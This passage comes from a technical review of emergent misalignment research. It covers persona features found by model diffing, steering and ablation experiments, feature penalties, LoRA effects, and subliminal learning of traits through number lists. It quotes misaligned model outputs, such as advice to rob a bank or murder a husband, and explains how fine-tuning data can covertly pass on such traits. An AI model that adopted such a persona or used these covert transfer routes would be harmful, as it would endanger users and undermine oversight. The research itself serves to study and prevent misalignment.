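Later tests showed limits to the control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) wrapped the eight questions in text that resembled the educational requests ("I'm preparing materials for my class"). GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of the wrapped questions but almost never to the plain ones. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both. For GPT-4o, the rate on wrapped questions was only 0.3%. Nadaf found no benefit from the educational framing in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The insecure-code models gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned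 answers, and the educational ones gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The stated purpose of the code clearly matters in OpenAI's models, but in GPT-4.1 it partly confines the misalignment to certain contexts rather than preventing it.

### Model diffing

The training examples concern code and the misaligned answers don't, so whatever connects them should be more general than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for it inside GPT-4o. (This is a team at OpenAI, and its first author is Miles Wang, not the Wang of the susceptibility studies.)

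"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" first tests whether training data from eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, can cause broad misalignment. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any subject led to broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it isn't just a loss of safety training.

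To find what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then used a procedure called *model diffing*:

1. Run the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it on the same 44 prompts, and record the average activation of every feature in each.
2. Calculate each feature's shift, which is its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before. Rank the features by shift and keep the top 1,000.
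3. Steer the original model with each of these features. For the most promising, adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment, and check that steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduces it.
4. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, and give it a name.

The first two steps can only show that a feature is correlated with the behaviour. A feature might become more active because fine-tuning made answers shorter or more conversational, without contributing to the harm. Step 3 tests whether the feature can influence the behaviour.

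### The toxic persona feature

The most powerful of the ten remaining features, number 10, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety rules by telling it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine correspond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

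This suggests a mechanism. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Making the model write more like a malicious speaker lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, because it makes flawed code or bad advice more probable. But the same speaker also behaves badly on other subjects. A *persona feature* is a feature that corresponds to such a speaker.

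Experiments with reinforcement learning add some support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for giving wrong answers. It too became misaligned, and the reasoning it wrote out before answering sometimes referred to adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information about how a malicious speaker talks than thousands of written examples do, so Wang and colleagues infer that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

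However, no single feature accounts for all of the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns matched the effect of any one feature. If there is an intermediate causal layer, it consists of several features in proportions that depend on the training data.

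The toxic persona feature can also predict misalignment. The shift in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, though partly because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by their shift in nine of those misaligned models. Training on mixtures of good and bad examples gave stronger evidence. With 5% bad examples, the feature's activation had already risen substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

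A feature could give this warning whether it helps cause misalignment or only correlates with it. The feature may also have been detecting misalignment that the test prompts missed. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on ordinary chat data mixed with 5% insecure code, and the models gave misaligned answers when told to format them as Python strings.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, but by the end of realignment that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training can therefore remove most of the broad misalignment without fully removing the narrow habit of writing insecure code, as one would expect if a general persona causes the misalignment but not all of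 the habit. Realignment may also leave some misalignment behind. After training a GPT-4o model on 10,000 examples of benign chat, Dubiński and colleagues still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data.

### A test on four open models

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's activations. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four models with public weights and existing sparse autoencoders. After they fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, it gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects.

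They also changed the comparison used in model diffing, measuring how much each feature differed between the model trained on bad advice and the model trained on good advice. Suppose a feature for drug names rises by 0.5 after either kind of medical training, while a feature for mockery rises by 0.3 after bad advice only. A comparison with the original model would rank the drug-name feature first. Comparing the two fine-tuned models gives the drug-name feature a difference of zero and the mockery feature a difference of 0.3.

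From the 200 features that rose most in each subject, they selected those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as deception or role-play, and then steered the models trained on good advice:

| Model | Candidate features | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
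| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) were effective. The feature behind the 62% figure activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. This is stricter than drawing from the whole autoencoder, because these features had also risen during fine-tuning. The random features' best misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features. The effect is therefore specific to certain features and not a general result of disturbing the model. They report this control for three models but not for Gemma 3, which showed the strongest effect.

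The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment it caused when steered. In Gemma 3, the feature that produced 62% misalignment when steered ranked between 87th and 120th by shift. The features that shifted most were mostly markers that accompanied misalignment without causing it.

Steering in the other direction gave mixed results. Subtracting the "evil assistant" feature from Gemma 3 lowered misalignment from 35% to 5% after medical training, but only from 25% to 16% after legal training. Subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. This makes sense if a model has several routes to misaligned answers and fine-tuning uses only some of them.

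Even successful suppression is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers choose how much of the feature to subtract and may subtract more than fine-tuning added. Misalignment might then fall because the intervention has made the model unusually harmless. In Llama, adding a feature for statements about being an assistant lowered misalignment from 23% to 2%. Fine-tuning had weakened this feature, so adding it may repair part of the damage or only mask it. A more direct test would reset each feature in the misaligned model to its value on the same prompt in the model trained on good advice, then measure how much misalignment remained.

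### Whether the direction is the same for all bad data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that different bad datasets only sometimes move a model in roughly the same direction. (They are not the Li and colleagues of the bracket experiments.) If one persona explained emergent misalignment everywhere, the directions should be similar in every case. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and compared these using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In an Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

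This conflicts with the result in GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature was active after training on insecure code as well as bad advice. The models and methods differ. A direction calculated from average activations includes anything else that distinguishes the answers, such as their format, whereas a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate out such differences. Format seems important, because when Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data but changed its form, for example by turning medical advice into code functions, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

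They propose that ordinary generalisation explains the effect. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's activation space. The fine-tuned model gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to this average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. A direct instruction to be evil produced no such pattern, so they conclude that fine-tuning does something different from giving the model an evil persona.

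That is a good argument against a complete change of character, which should show on every prompt. It doesn't rule out a persona feature that becomes more active as prompts get closer to the training data. The misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues could trigger with suitable contexts would fit such a feature. Measuring the feature on near and distant prompts, and checking whether it accounts for the effect of distance, would help decide between the two explanations.

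### Where the persona features come from

The upstream link here combines two claims, that pretraining created the persona features and that bad fine-tuning data strengthens them. The comparisons between good and bad advice support the second claim well.

There is good evidence that something like a persona exists in a model before it is trained on the bad data. Nadaf had an ordinary Qwen model process identical answers twice, once after a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start) that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations lay along similar directions across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. But this model had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, so the result doesn't show which stage of training produced the directions.

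Vetter and colleagues looked for the source in web text. They took one million documents from an open pretraining corpus, split equally among 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects. Many came from opinion blogs and from fan pages about fictional characters.

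They then fine-tuned models on this material. For three of the features, they turned 1,000 documents into question-and-answer pairs in two ways. In one version, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. As a control, they also made synthetic pairs from random documents. At the same learning rate (the size of each training step), the rates of misaligned answers were:

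| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, lightly edited | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from the same documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the human-written documents do not reliably cause misalignment, and that the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing of model-written text plays an important part. They attribute most of the synthetic effect to the content of the selected documents. The table supports this for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 random documents produced more than half of the effect.

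The comparison between human and synthetic text is also less clear than it appears from the overall rates, because the human-written documents made 73% of Gemma 2's answers and 32% of Gemma 3's incoherent, and incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. Among the coherent answers, about 9% of Gemma 2's were misaligned after human-written text and about 7% after synthetic text. For Gemma 3, the figures are about 7% and 12%. These percentages are based on few answers, and the answers that stayed coherent may be unusual, but the human-written text seems to have damaged the models too much for a fair test.

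These experiments provide little evidence for or against the claim that persona features come from stories of villains and domination. The search shows which texts activate the features in a trained model, but those may not be the texts that produced them. A feature that represents malicious speakers would respond to fictional villains whatever text it was learned from. The corpus is also a stand-in for the real pretraining data, which the developers of the four models haven't published.

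The failure of the human-written text to cause misalignment doesn't refute the claim either. Pretraining could build a representation of villains from stories without giving the model any tendency to answer users as a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on synthetic pairs attaches an existing persona to the assistant role and adds little that is new, which would explain why a few thousand examples are enough. Their explanation remains a conjecture because they didn't vary the question-and-answer format separately from the writing style.

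Fine-tuning models on the unedited top 1,000 documents for each feature raised 21 of the 23 features, eight of them enough to enter the top 200. The models' outputs often resembled web pages rather than a malicious assistant's answers. Raising a persona feature somewhat is therefore not sufficient for emergent misalignment, though training on bad advice may raise the important features further or in a different combination.

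To test whether the features come from such documents, experimenters would have to remove the documents from the pretraining data, train a new model and see whether the features still formed. They would then fine-tune both this model and a control model on bad advice, where the control's pretraining data had an equal number of random documents removed. Vetter and colleagues say that such an experiment was beyond their computing budget.

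### Tracing misalignment to data through a direction

For fine-tuning data, where retraining is cheap, researchers can connect individual examples to a persona more directly. Ordinary influence functions, applied to a particular output, tend to pick out examples that share words with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the output with an internal direction. In the formula for the influence of an example *z* on a measure *M*, they set

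*M* = *v* · *a*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the model's activations on a test prompt *x* and *v* is the direction, for example one for "evil". The product is large when the activations point along *v*. The method therefore ranks training examples by how much they push the model towards the trait, whatever words they contain.

For one prompt about taking revenge, the ordinary method returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, apparently because the model's answer had mentioned laws and identity checks. Concept Influence returned examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

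Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty maths solutions. Removing the most influential examples before training made the models less evil, and training only on those examples made them more evil. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an average evil score of only about 1 out of 100, while training on its most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

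It takes 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A much faster method, which only measures how far each example's own activations point along *v*, takes 57 seconds. It did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour of interest, but sometimes failed completely on the maths errors. A wrong calculation doesn't look evil, so finding the harm requires measuring how the example changes the weights. On a real collection of human-written conversations, where the harmful material was openly toxic, the faster method gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, and an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

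These experiments show that the selected examples affect the behaviour, but they give weaker evidence that the effect passes through *v*. If *v* were only a marker that rises whenever misalignment does, removing the examples that raise it would still reduce misalignment. Filtering the data changes both how far the model moves along *v* and everything else it learns from the examples, a problem shared by the duplicated texts in the induction-head experiments. Separating these effects would require training on the bad examples while keeping the model from moving along *v*.

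## Blocking the persona direction during fine-tuning

Several groups have run blocking tests, in which a model trains on the bad examples while a persona direction is kept out of its activations. This is the most direct way to test whether persona directions are mediators, because it blocks the direction without changing the training data.

### Removing a direction and supplying it

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. On every pass through the training data, they *project out* a chosen direction *v* (of length 1) from the activations *h*:

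*h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* is the activations' value along *v*, and the subtraction sets this value to zero. The rest of the training runs as usual, and Casademunt and colleagues test the finished model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report that the method reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. One drawback is that somebody has to produce a misaligned model first, because the directions come from comparing it with the original.

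A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning on bad data, which seems to be the opposite of blocking it, and stop adding it when they test the model. They call this *preventative steering*. (Runjin Chen is not one of the two Chens in the induction-head and BERT experiments.)

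Adding a direction and removing it can have the same result because both take away the pressure on the weights to produce the trait. In this invented example, the bad data is easiest to fit when the activations have a value of 5 along the persona direction, and the original model has a value of 1:

| During training | Value before any learning | What the weights learn to add | Value at test time, without the intervention |
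|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 | 7 | 8 |

When the experimenter adds 4, the activations already have the value that fits the data, so the model has nothing left to learn along this direction. Under projection, the value stays at 0 whatever the weights do, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. It might learn only the specific task, which the post *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* calls narrow learning. If the experimenter subtracts instead, the weights can compensate, and the model overshoots once the subtraction stops. In real training, the weights won't compensate this exactly.

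In an independent audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that preventative steering only partly works. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the corresponding trait to between 89% and 100% without steering. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy still reached 28% to 76% and hallucination 70% to 95%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

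In the smaller Qwen model, steering with the hallucination vector lowered the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers from 72% to 4%, while hallucination fell only to 77%. Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the drop in harmful answers may have occurred because the steering reversed the weakening of refusals caused by the hallucination data. Either way, a vector named after one trait can affect others more strongly. Each of their figures comes from a single run, and they did not compare the persona vectors with random ones.

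### Penalising twenty features

A third method leaves the activations alone and changes the loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used model diffing to find 20 sparse-autoencoder features that control misalignment in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, after fine-tuning a copy on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × sum of (each feature's rise above its value in the original model)²

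The penalty applies only to changes toward misalignment, so for features that the bad data had weakened, it penalizes decreases instead of increases.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice, 40% of answers were misaligned. A strong penalty lowered this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other training data, including bad legal advice and code with security flaws. Averaged over six such datasets, a penalty of intermediate strength removed 93% of the misalignment and lowered performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. Penalising random features, or features chosen only for how much they had shifted, at most partly reduced misalignment.

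This comes close to what a blocking test for mediation requires. The narrow task here is to give bad advice in one subject, so the models kept a harmful habit, but it spread far less to other subjects. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, preventative steering and three other methods all reduced narrow-task performance more for the same reduction in misalignment.

But these results are for one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for several more, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. They tested where it came from:

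- Freezing the later layers did not prevent the return, so the model was not simply working around the penalty downstream.
- Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, while the model wrote its answer, eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer.
- A new search at that layer found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

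Training most likely built a substitute path through neighbouring directions. The 20 features carry most of the effect in a short run, but a long enough run can produce it without them.

### Holding out a subspace found before fine-tuning

All of the directions above except persona vectors come from a model that had already become misaligned, so fine-tuning could have created them. In July 2026, Nadaf tested directions found by comparing reckless and cautious speakers in an ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before training any misaligned model, Nadaf saved a *subspace* of up to four directions at each of three middle layers, where the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions.

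Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations, and removed the projection before testing. Over three seeds and 2,100 answers per condition, misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. With bad advice about extreme sports, the projection reduced misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0%. Misalignment was 0.02% after a second pass through the financial data, by which point it had begun to return in some of the feature-penalty experiments.

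The subspace overlaps considerably with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so the projection might have worked by disturbing that character. Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, and the model again gave no misaligned answers.

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace's main direction to the activations of the original model, with no fine-tuning at all. The dose is the length of the added vector as a share of the activations' typical length:

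| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98% |

Random vectors of the same length caused no misalignment at these doses. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5% of answers remained coherent, so the misalignment rate is not very informative. The experiment shows that this direction can produce more misalignment than fine-tuning did, but not that fine-tuning moves the model by a similar amount along it.

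### Whether the projection stopped the learning

Nadaf's block also removed the behaviour that the data was meant to teach. The model gave reckless answers to 90% of the financial questions after ordinary fine-tuning, but to none after fine-tuning with the subspace held out. This 90-point drop exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Nadaf had set in advance.

So the projection may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on any subject, including finance, rather than just stopping bad financial advice from spreading to other subjects. The average alignment score was 34 out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 93 after fine-tuning with the projection, close to the 95 that the original model scored with a small random vector added. These scores are consistent with this explanation because they suggest that the blocked model behaves much like one that was never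 trained on the bad data.

A model that learned harmless material under the same projection kept its narrow task completely, but Nadaf points out that this doesn't rule out the possibility that the block prevents learning in general. The test measures the narrow task with the same alignment score as the misalignment, so anything that makes all answers more aligned gives a bad model zero on its narrow task and a harmless one full marks. Measuring how well each model predicts the financial advice would be more informative.

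Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser is itself part of the persona, in which case no block could remove the persona and keep the reckless advice. This may be right, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu largely separated the two in another model, using narrower interventions. Alternatively, the subspace may represent bad characters in general, including ones a user asks the model to play. When Nadaf instead stopped training from changing a related set of weight directions, the model's score for portraying a bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50. The same constraint on random directions left the score at 9.56.

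The random control is also weaker than it looks. Four random directions out of 5,120 contain on average about 0.08% of the activations' squared length, whereas the persona subspace contains far more. A fairer control would project out directions that contain as much of the squared length as the persona subspace but are unrelated to character. All of these results also come from one author and one model, so the fall to 0.0% needs replication before it can be treated as strong evidence.

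### Blocking the weights instead of the activations

Nadaf also tried to block the subspace by filtering the weight updates. Nadaf trained only the matrices that write into the residual stream and removed the part of each update that pointed into the subspace. With the filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it, and the model learned the narrow task normally. The filter does not guarantee that activations stay out of the subspace, because the original weights can still write into it when their inputs change. This may be why the filter failed.

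Three attempts to repair a misaligned model by editing its weights also failed. The first was meant to remove the harmful tendency but keep the ability to portray a bad character, and it reduced that ability at least as much as the tendency. The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes made during fine-tuning. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. The third removed the subspace from the matrices that write to it. Adding the persona direction at a dose of 0.15 still brought the misalignment back, just as in the unedited model. About 97% of the newly measured subspace lay within the directions that Nadaf had removed.

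All three edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, so another method might succeed. Nadaf also evaluated them by the probability the model assigned to prepared misaligned answers, rather than by answers the model generated. Still, the results show that a direction can strongly affect behaviour even when it is not easy to target in the weights.

### The same data with different training methods

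Nadaf and Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method than adjusting every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

new matrix = *W* + *BA*

The *rank* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, full fine-tuning trains 26 million weights, while LoRA at rank 1 trains 10,240.

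Drake and Eberstadt, also in July 2026, found that this choice can decide whether insecure code causes broad misalignment. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on identical data with both methods. They also compared the resulting shift in activations with a persona direction, using cosine similarity:

| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Similarity of the shift to the persona direction |
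|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The LoRA figures are from one run per rank, but the contrast between rank 32 and full fine-tuning held up with four more seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment at other learning rates and training lengths. The fully fine-tuned models often answered in code, which could have hidden some misalignment. But when Drake and Eberstadt prompted a related coding model to reason in words first, about 90% of its answers were prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

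Their explanation is that rank-1 LoRA has little capacity to learn a new mechanism for writing insecure code, so it relies on a malicious character that the model can already represent. Full fine-tuning, on their account, has enough capacity to learn a dedicated mechanism without using the character. In support, they steered the original model slightly towards the persona and found that its loss on insecure code fell. After full fine-tuning, the same steering made almost no difference. However, steering the original model also lowered its loss on *secure* code, by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit is unrelated to security flaws.

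The effect of the fine-tuning method depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. The result for code also doesn't hold for all models. The smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment at any LoRA rank, and Wang and colleagues had misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the effect depends on how close the training task is to the persona inside a given model, but they concede that their direct measure of this distance is weak.

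The arrow from the data to the persona in the causal graph therefore depends on the optimiser. A claim that the persona mediates the effect of insecure code is incomplete without the model and the training method.

### Where the two July papers conflict

The interventions in these papers happened at different times, which affects what they can show. Each rate below is comparable only with others in its row, because the papers used different questions and counted answers differently:

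| Model and training data | Intervention | Ordinary rate | Rate with intervention | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: 14B, LoRA, financial advice | Projection during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf: 14B, existing misaligned model | Projection after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: 32B, LoRA, insecure code | Projection during training | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
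| Drake and Eberstadt: 32B, full fine-tuning, medical advice | Projection after training | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: 7B, full fine-tuning, medical advice | Subtraction during training | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

In both papers, projecting out the direction after training removes only part of the misalignment, about a third in one case and half in the other. Because these experiments ablate a finished model, they don't show whether the model needed the direction to become misaligned.

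Subtracting the persona direction during training doubled misalignment. The increase appeared with all three seeds, and subtracting random directions did not cause it. The invented example predicts this result for subtraction, and Drake and Eberstadt give much the same explanation. The result is therefore evidence that the persona direction plays a causal role, even though subtracting it backfired as a safety measure.

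They also steered a model towards the persona while training it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with random directions. They concluded that pushing a model along the persona direction isn't enough to install the trait. But preventative steering relies on a model not learning what the experimenter already supplies, so this result was to be expected whether or not the persona is a mediator.

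Studies disagree about when removing the direction works. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that it helps when the training data is covertly bad, like insecure code, and can backfire when the data is openly harmful, like bad medical advice. But Nadaf's financial and sports advice are openly harmful by Drake and Eberstadt's classification, and projection eliminated misalignment from both. The feature penalty also worked on openly bad advice, so openness alone can't explain the failure. The run that backfired also used subtraction instead of projection and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-weight model on medical advice would show which of these two differences matters.

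Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad data act through the same persona. Nadaf argues for one shared structure and found that three misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction. After correcting for directions along which all activations tend to vary, Drake and Eberstadt found only weak similarities, from 0.03 to 0.27, between the directions for four kinds of data. Removing the code direction did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. The feature penalty gives some support to a shared structure, because 20 features found with financial advice also worked for flawed code. However, 20 features can cover several partly separate directions.

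The experiments support partial mediation. The best evidence comes from the feature penalty and from Drake and Eberstadt's projection during LoRA training, since both reduced misalignment more than their controls did and left much of the narrow behaviour in place. The projection result is less secure because it rests on one seed. With the persona direction projected out, the model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% under the random projection. Ordinary training gave 27.8% on what appears to be the same measure, so projecting out any direction may have weakened the narrow learning. The comparison with the random projection only partly corrects for this.

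## Traits passed on through unrelated data

Insecure code and bad financial advice look harmful, so a careful reader could guess that training on them is risky. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where reading the data would not reveal what a model learns from it. A model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists acquired the same preference. They called this *subliminal learning*, and Nature published the study in April 2026. The result is hard to explain with any account of intermediate causal layers that starts from the meaning of the training text.

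### Owls in number sequences

The first model is the *teacher* and the second is the *student*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues short lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators in the right format.
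3. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the same original model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

In the original experiment with GPT-4.1, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Misalignment spreads in the same way. The Live Science headline quotes a student's advice to a user who was fed up with her husband. Misalignment still spread when the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, as MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the misalignment experiment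 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, the student gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, compared with 0% before. Traits also pass through program code and written-out reasoning.

The numbers look arbitrary, but the system prompt slightly changes the probability of each one. Liu and colleagues measure this with a *preference gap*:

gap = log-probability of the list with the trait prompt − log-probability without it

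A single list can have a negative gap, but the average gap over the teacher's own lists can't be negative, because the teacher samples more often from whatever the prompt has made more probable.

### A classifier that learns digits from noise

The original study also included a much simpler experiment. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. A small network takes images of handwritten digits as input and has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

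The student never trained on a digit or a label, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the two groups of outputs interact only through the hidden layers they share. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which also shifts the three extra outputs. To reproduce that shift, the student has to change its own hidden layers, and because it started with the same weights as the teacher, it tends to change them in a similar way.

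### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the teacher is one small training step away from the student's starting weights. A small step of training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever inputs the outputs are for. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument is short:

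- teacher's weights = *θ* + Δ
- change in the teacher's outputs ≈ *J*Δ
- student's step = *η* *J*ᵀ(*J*Δ)
- overlap between the two steps = Δ · *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

Here *θ* is the shared starting point, Δ is the teacher's step, *η* is the student's learning rate, and *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The overlap is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The choice of inputs affects only *J*, so numbers or noise can work as well as text about owls. If Δ lowered the teacher's loss on some task, a student step that overlaps with Δ lowers that loss too.

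The proof uses the same *J* twice, first to turn the teacher's weight change into outputs and then to turn those outputs back into a weight change. In an invented example, a model's preference for owls rises with a weight *a*, and its score for the number 417 is *a* + 2*b*. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's *a* rises to 0.1, so its score also rises to 0.1. Training a student to match this score raises both of its weights, which strengthens its preference for owls. But in a second model, where the score for 417 is −*a* + 2*b*, training on the same score lowers *a* and weakens the preference.

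The theorem covers one small step and gives its direction but not its size. Kitkana and Arora found that, over a full run of the digit experiment, the student's updates pointed towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. The average cosine similarity between the updates and that direction was only 0.0075, but this weak alignment was enough because it was repeated over many steps. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher has a system prompt but the same weights as the student.

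### Students that start from different weights

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer largely fails when teacher and student come from different base models. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. They even let each student pick the 10,000 lists, out of 40,000, with the largest preference gap by its own probabilities:

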